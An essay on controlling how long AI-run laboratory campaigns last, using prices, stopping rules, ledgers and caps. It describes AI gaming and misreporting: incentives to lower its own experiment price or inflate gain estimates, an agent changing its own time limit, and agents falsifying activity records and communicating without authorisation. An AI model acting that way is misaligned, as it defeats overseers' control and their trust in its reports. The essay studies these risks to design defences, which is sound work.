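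A recent campaign shows that people can set limits once and then leave a system to work. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent run a chemical analyser on 28 small reaction mixtures, each in its own well on a plate. A researcher approved the objective, the method, the permitted wells and the number of injections (runs of the analyser). The agent then needed no approval for individual injections. Its longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The researcher had set a limit on injections rather than a price, but a price in the stopping rule would also let a researcher leave the agent to work alone.

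### A price in the prompt or in the code

In Cheng and Huan's method, the stopping rule is a line of code that subtracts the price. An agent built on a language model may have the price only in its written instructions, which seems much less reliable.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answered questions by searching a small set of documents. An agent could take up to eight actions, and in some runs the search tool had failed and returned irrelevant paragraphs. Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions and mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions.

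Stopping would have been right even if searches were free. In runs with a failing tool, the smaller models answered correctly 15 to 17% of the time when made to answer at that point, and at most 7% of the time when they continued.

Zhang and colleagues then told the agents their budget and a price of 0.05 per call, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The smaller models still waited until the last permitted action to answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, took some account of the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. In a related test without a price, when the stated budget doubled from eight actions to sixteen, the smaller models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to a failing tool and got no more answers right.

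The researchers had more success when they took the decision to stop away from the agent. After the agent judged five results in a row useless, the surrounding program forced it to answer. Every model then succeeded more often with a failing tool, and doubling the budget did not change the stopping point.

These were question-answering tasks, and most of the models were small. The researchers tried only one price, always alongside a stated deadline, so the results can't show how far a tenfold price change would move the stopping point. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports a similar weakness in other simple tasks, where language-model agents failed to balance the cost of exploring against its benefit even after reinforcement learning. A laboratory that wants campaign length to follow the price should therefore use code to compare the cost of another experiment with its benefit.

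### Who says what an experiment is worth

Even when people fix the price in code, the system still estimates the expected information gain that the price is compared with. If it doubles every estimate, the campaign runs as if someone had halved the price. A person who sets a price of 0.1 nats therefore has little control over the campaign's length unless they can check the system's estimates.

A system might inflate its estimates on purpose or simply get them wrong. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem. Its Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that assigns probabilities to statements, trains on a fixed dataset, and the training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. The Predictor therefore gets no reward for prolonging a campaign with an inflated estimate.

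They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a safety filter, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold. Under their theorem, the chance that training produces one is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training error, among those that random initialisation could produce. The second is the factor by which training might raise that fraction. If the fraction were one in a billion and the factor a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

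These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either number. The authors argue that the fraction is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that the factor is small because nothing in the training favours harm. The theorem gives little reassurance if either argument fails.

The safety argument covers only goals that might arise inside the Predictor. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. These exclusions matter for campaign length because a single unnoticed calibration error can make a campaign run twice as long as it should, even without a hidden goal or coordination.

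In this design, a separate program called the scaffold takes the actions. It calls the Predictor, determines how to use its answers, and is supposed to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the same division, in which the scaffold plans and proposes actions while a surrounding layer of software controls its tools and permissions. The scaffold's criteria could naturally include a price and a stopping rule. An honest Predictor would make both more reliable, but it wouldn't make a badly written scaffold stop.

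### Experiments that nobody meters

An experiment that the meter doesn't record has a price of zero, whatever price someone has set. If a system is charged 0.05 nats for each assay but nothing for calibration runs, it has a reason to keep ordering calibration runs as long as they provide any information about the theories, so one unmetered source of information is enough to remove the campaign's stopping point.

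A meter can easily miss experiments even when nobody is trying to avoid it, as happened in the campaign run by Liu and colleagues. The agent submitted 11 injections before the researcher approved the campaign, and the analyser ran one blank sample during method development. None of these runs counted towards the limit. The campaign itself used 20 of its 30 permitted injections, but the analyser ran 32 times in total.

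The injection count also did not include the agent's reasoning. In later simulations that replayed the recorded data, the agent spent 10 to 24 minutes reasoning per campaign for limits of 8 to 24 injections. Each injection would have taken 15 minutes, so reasoning added relatively little time. But the agent's calls to the language model cost money, and the researchers cut short their tests of the largest limits because those campaigns needed so many calls.

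One remedy is to put the meter on the instrument, so that it counts every run, whichever campaign ordered it. Another is to refuse any action that has no price. The analyser in this campaign accepted only methods on an approved list, so unlisted methods were unavailable rather than free. Computing time needs a price too, especially when the system can learn from simulations.

### Hazards left out of the price

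Leaving a hazard out of the price lengthens the campaign and can also make the system favour hazardous experiments. Suppose two assays are equally informative. The first costs \$100, all of it included in the price. The second is priced at \$90, which leaves out a hazard that should add \$50. The system will choose the second every time, although its actual cost is \$140.

Adding the \$50 solves the problem if somebody knows about the hazard. For dangers that are hard to value, a veto works better than a price. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI itself to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments. The software checks in the analyser campaign controlled access to the instrument but didn't judge whether an experiment was hazardous. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent that would assess hazards before anyone approves the limits.

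A veto on single experiments can still let risk build up over a campaign. If each assay has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a spill, they all pass a filter set at 1 in 1,000, but over a thousand assays the chance of at least one spill is 9.5%. The laboratory therefore also needs a limit on the total hazard, particularly if the harm rises steeply, as in the comparison of prices and quantities.

### What a system could gain from a lower price

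So far the system has taken the price as given. If it can change the price and scores its plans by their net value, it has a reason to lower it. In the linear-Gaussian benchmark, suppose the actual cost of an experiment is 0.1 nats:

| Price the system uses | Experiments | Net value at that price (nats) | Net value at the actual cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 3.65 | −0.85 |
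| 0.001 | 500 | 4.80 | −44.70 |

Cutting the price from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the best net value in the system's own calculation by about 1.15 nats, but the laboratory loses 3.35 nats because it still pays the actual cost of all fifty experiments.

The 1.15 nats follow from a general rule. When the price falls slightly, the best net value rises by the size of the cut times the number of experiments planned. That number is about $1/(2c)$ at a price of $c$, so the total benefit of a tenfold cut is

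$$\int_{0.01}^{0.1} \frac{dc}{2c} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10 \approx 1.15$$

The next tenfold cut in the price is worth as much to the system as the last. The system would also gain from lowering the price below zero, because a negative price would reward it for every experiment. The software should therefore reject zero and negative prices.

Whether the system has an incentive to lower the price depends on how its objective is written. In the recursion for the continuation value, the price is a constant, so no plan can change it. The incentive appears if the price becomes part of the state and some available action affects it. Even then, the designer can have the system score every future experiment at today's price. Lowering the price would then lead to fifty experiments charged at 0.1 each, for a net value of −0.85, so the system would do better to leave the price unchanged.

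A system trained by trial and error can learn to lower the recorded price of its experiments without planning to. If an action happens to lower that price, the action's recorded net value rises, and training makes the action more likely. In 2024, Sakana's AI Scientist, an early research agent, changed its own time limit.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to look for this problem in a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its utility. It has a separate incentive, to respond to the variable, if every best policy takes the variable into account. The laboratory wants the agent to have an incentive to respond to the price but not to control it.

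A system that can't change the price itself can still influence it through the person who sets it. Suppose an operator reviews the price after every ten experiments and lowers it when the system's reports look promising. A system that plans beyond the review then has a reason to write promising reports. The operator can remove this incentive by changing the price only on evidence that the system doesn't write, such as invoices.

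A system that answers one query at a time, with the price given in the query, gains nothing by trying to lower the price. It can't change a price it has already received, and it doesn't benefit from a lower price later. In the Scientist AI proposal, each query starts a fresh copy with no memory of earlier ones. In the 2026 paper, the Predictor's output must likewise depend only on the current query.

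In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues add a precaution to keep a system that designs experiments from tampering with its sources of information. They would exclude tampering from the permitted experiments and have the system reason about a hypothetical world that doesn't contain its own computations. The system would then not form a plan to edit its code or lower the price of an experiment. The laboratory would still have to lock the file that holds the price, because the precaution only limits what the system considers.

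The same authors warn that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. A scaffold that runs a whole campaign does something close to this. If the scaffold also remembers past results and plans to maximise net value over many queries, it can bring back the incentive to lower the price, even if the Predictor has none.

### When the system estimates its own costs

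A laboratory may set λ, the exchange rate between money and nats, and let the system estimate each experiment's cost in dollars. People then control only one of the two quantities that determine the price. Even an unbiased cost model can give estimates that are too low for the experiments the system chooses, by about 31% in the earlier example with ten assays. In the linear-Gaussian benchmark, an error of that size would lengthen the campaign by about 45% but lose only 0.04 nats.

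Letting the system benefit from underestimating the cost of experiments is riskier. If its training rewards net value calculated from its own estimates, each halving of the estimated cost adds 0.35 nats to its score, and nothing corrects the estimates. The laboratory should train the cost model only to match invoices, and charge the campaign the invoiced amount after each experiment. People still have to set prices for things that aren't invoiced, such as delay and hazard.

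### Keeping the meter honest

The most useful remedy is a ledger that the system can't write to. Wen and Liu's benchmark has one, and its agents can reach the laboratory only through a narrow interface. A separate program without network access checks the ledger against the underlying measurements. Wen and Liu don't charge agents for rejected requests, which is reasonable in a benchmark, but a physical laboratory should charge for a rejected request that takes up a technician's time.

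Records that an agent can influence are much weaker evidence. Lu and Bengio report that during cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. An external ledger prevents such misreporting for everything that passes through it. It can't count experiments that bypass it, so someone should regularly compare its total with the instrument's own count. In the analyser campaign, that comparison would have shown 20 experiments in the ledger and 32 on the instrument.

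### Hiding the price

A laboratory could also hide the price from the system so that the system has no price to alter. The system would report expected gains, and a separate program would compare them with the price and end the campaign.

A system that doesn't know the price can't plan well. In Cheng and Huan's pollution search, the sensor moved in short steps only because its training had included a price for distance. A separate program that checks one experiment at a time would also have the weaknesses of a one-step rule. And a system that remembers earlier campaigns could work out the price from where they ended.

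It is usually better to show the system the price, as an input that it can read but not change, than to hide it. The system can then respond to the price, as the laboratory wants, without controlling it. Hiding the price makes more sense if the laboratory suspects the system of inflating its estimates to get past the threshold.

### A second estimate of the gain

The laboratory can check the system's estimates by having a second model predict the gain from each experiment and using the lower of the two figures. If one model then overstates a gain tenfold, the other model's estimate still ends the campaign at about the right time.

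This precaution does little harm. If both estimates are right on average, with independent errors of about 20%, the lower one will be about 11% too low on average. In the linear-Gaussian benchmark, that shortens a campaign by about a tenth and loses less than 0.01 nats.

The second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both models are trained on the same data and assume the instrument is perfectly calibrated, both will overstate the gain. The laboratory therefore still needs the earlier checks on its predictions and instruments.

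### A cap that stays where people put it

A hard cap on the number of experiments limits the loss when other controls fail. In the benchmark where each experiment actually costs 0.1 nats, the right length is five experiments. With a cap of ten, the laboratory loses at most 0.15 nats from an overlong campaign, however low the price falls. Without the cap, it loses 3.35 nats at a price of 0.01. The cap can't help if the system stops too early, and people may raise it for poor reasons.

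In the analyser campaign, the researcher approved a cap of 20 injections, then raised it to 30 about twenty minutes later so that every well could be measured. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval process. The agent had no part in the change, which Liu and colleagues report as a weakness of their system. The cap was out of the agent's reach, but a person could still change it informally. A better interface would let people change a cap only with a stated reason and a second approval.

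The size of a cap can also change how an agent searches. In the simulated campaigns, the agent typically measured the best mixture at about its seventh injection. In a single run with 28 injections, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best mixture only at the 21st, though that run may not be typical. Hiding the cap might not prevent this waste, since the agents Zhang and colleagues tested mostly searched until they ran out of actions, even when they weren't told their limit. A generous cap therefore works best with a price that the surrounding program enforces.

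### Noticing that control has failed

The ledger should also record why each campaign stopped. *ERRAND* (2026), which concerns how agents maintain their memory within a budget, has a spending ledger that records why the agent didn't spend, distinguishing a choice not to spend from having reached the budget cap. If nine out of ten laboratory campaigns end at the cap, the price isn't controlling their length, even if no campaign has exceeded its limit.

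Someone also has to act on the records. At OpenAI, a team saw some of the unauthorised communication between agents in late May 2026, but according to Lu and Bengio, nobody connected it to a wider problem until security monitoring prompted an investigation on 19 July. A laboratory can reduce such delays by deciding in advance what would count as a failure. When a campaign passes the review length set from its forecast, the program can pause it until a named person restarts it.
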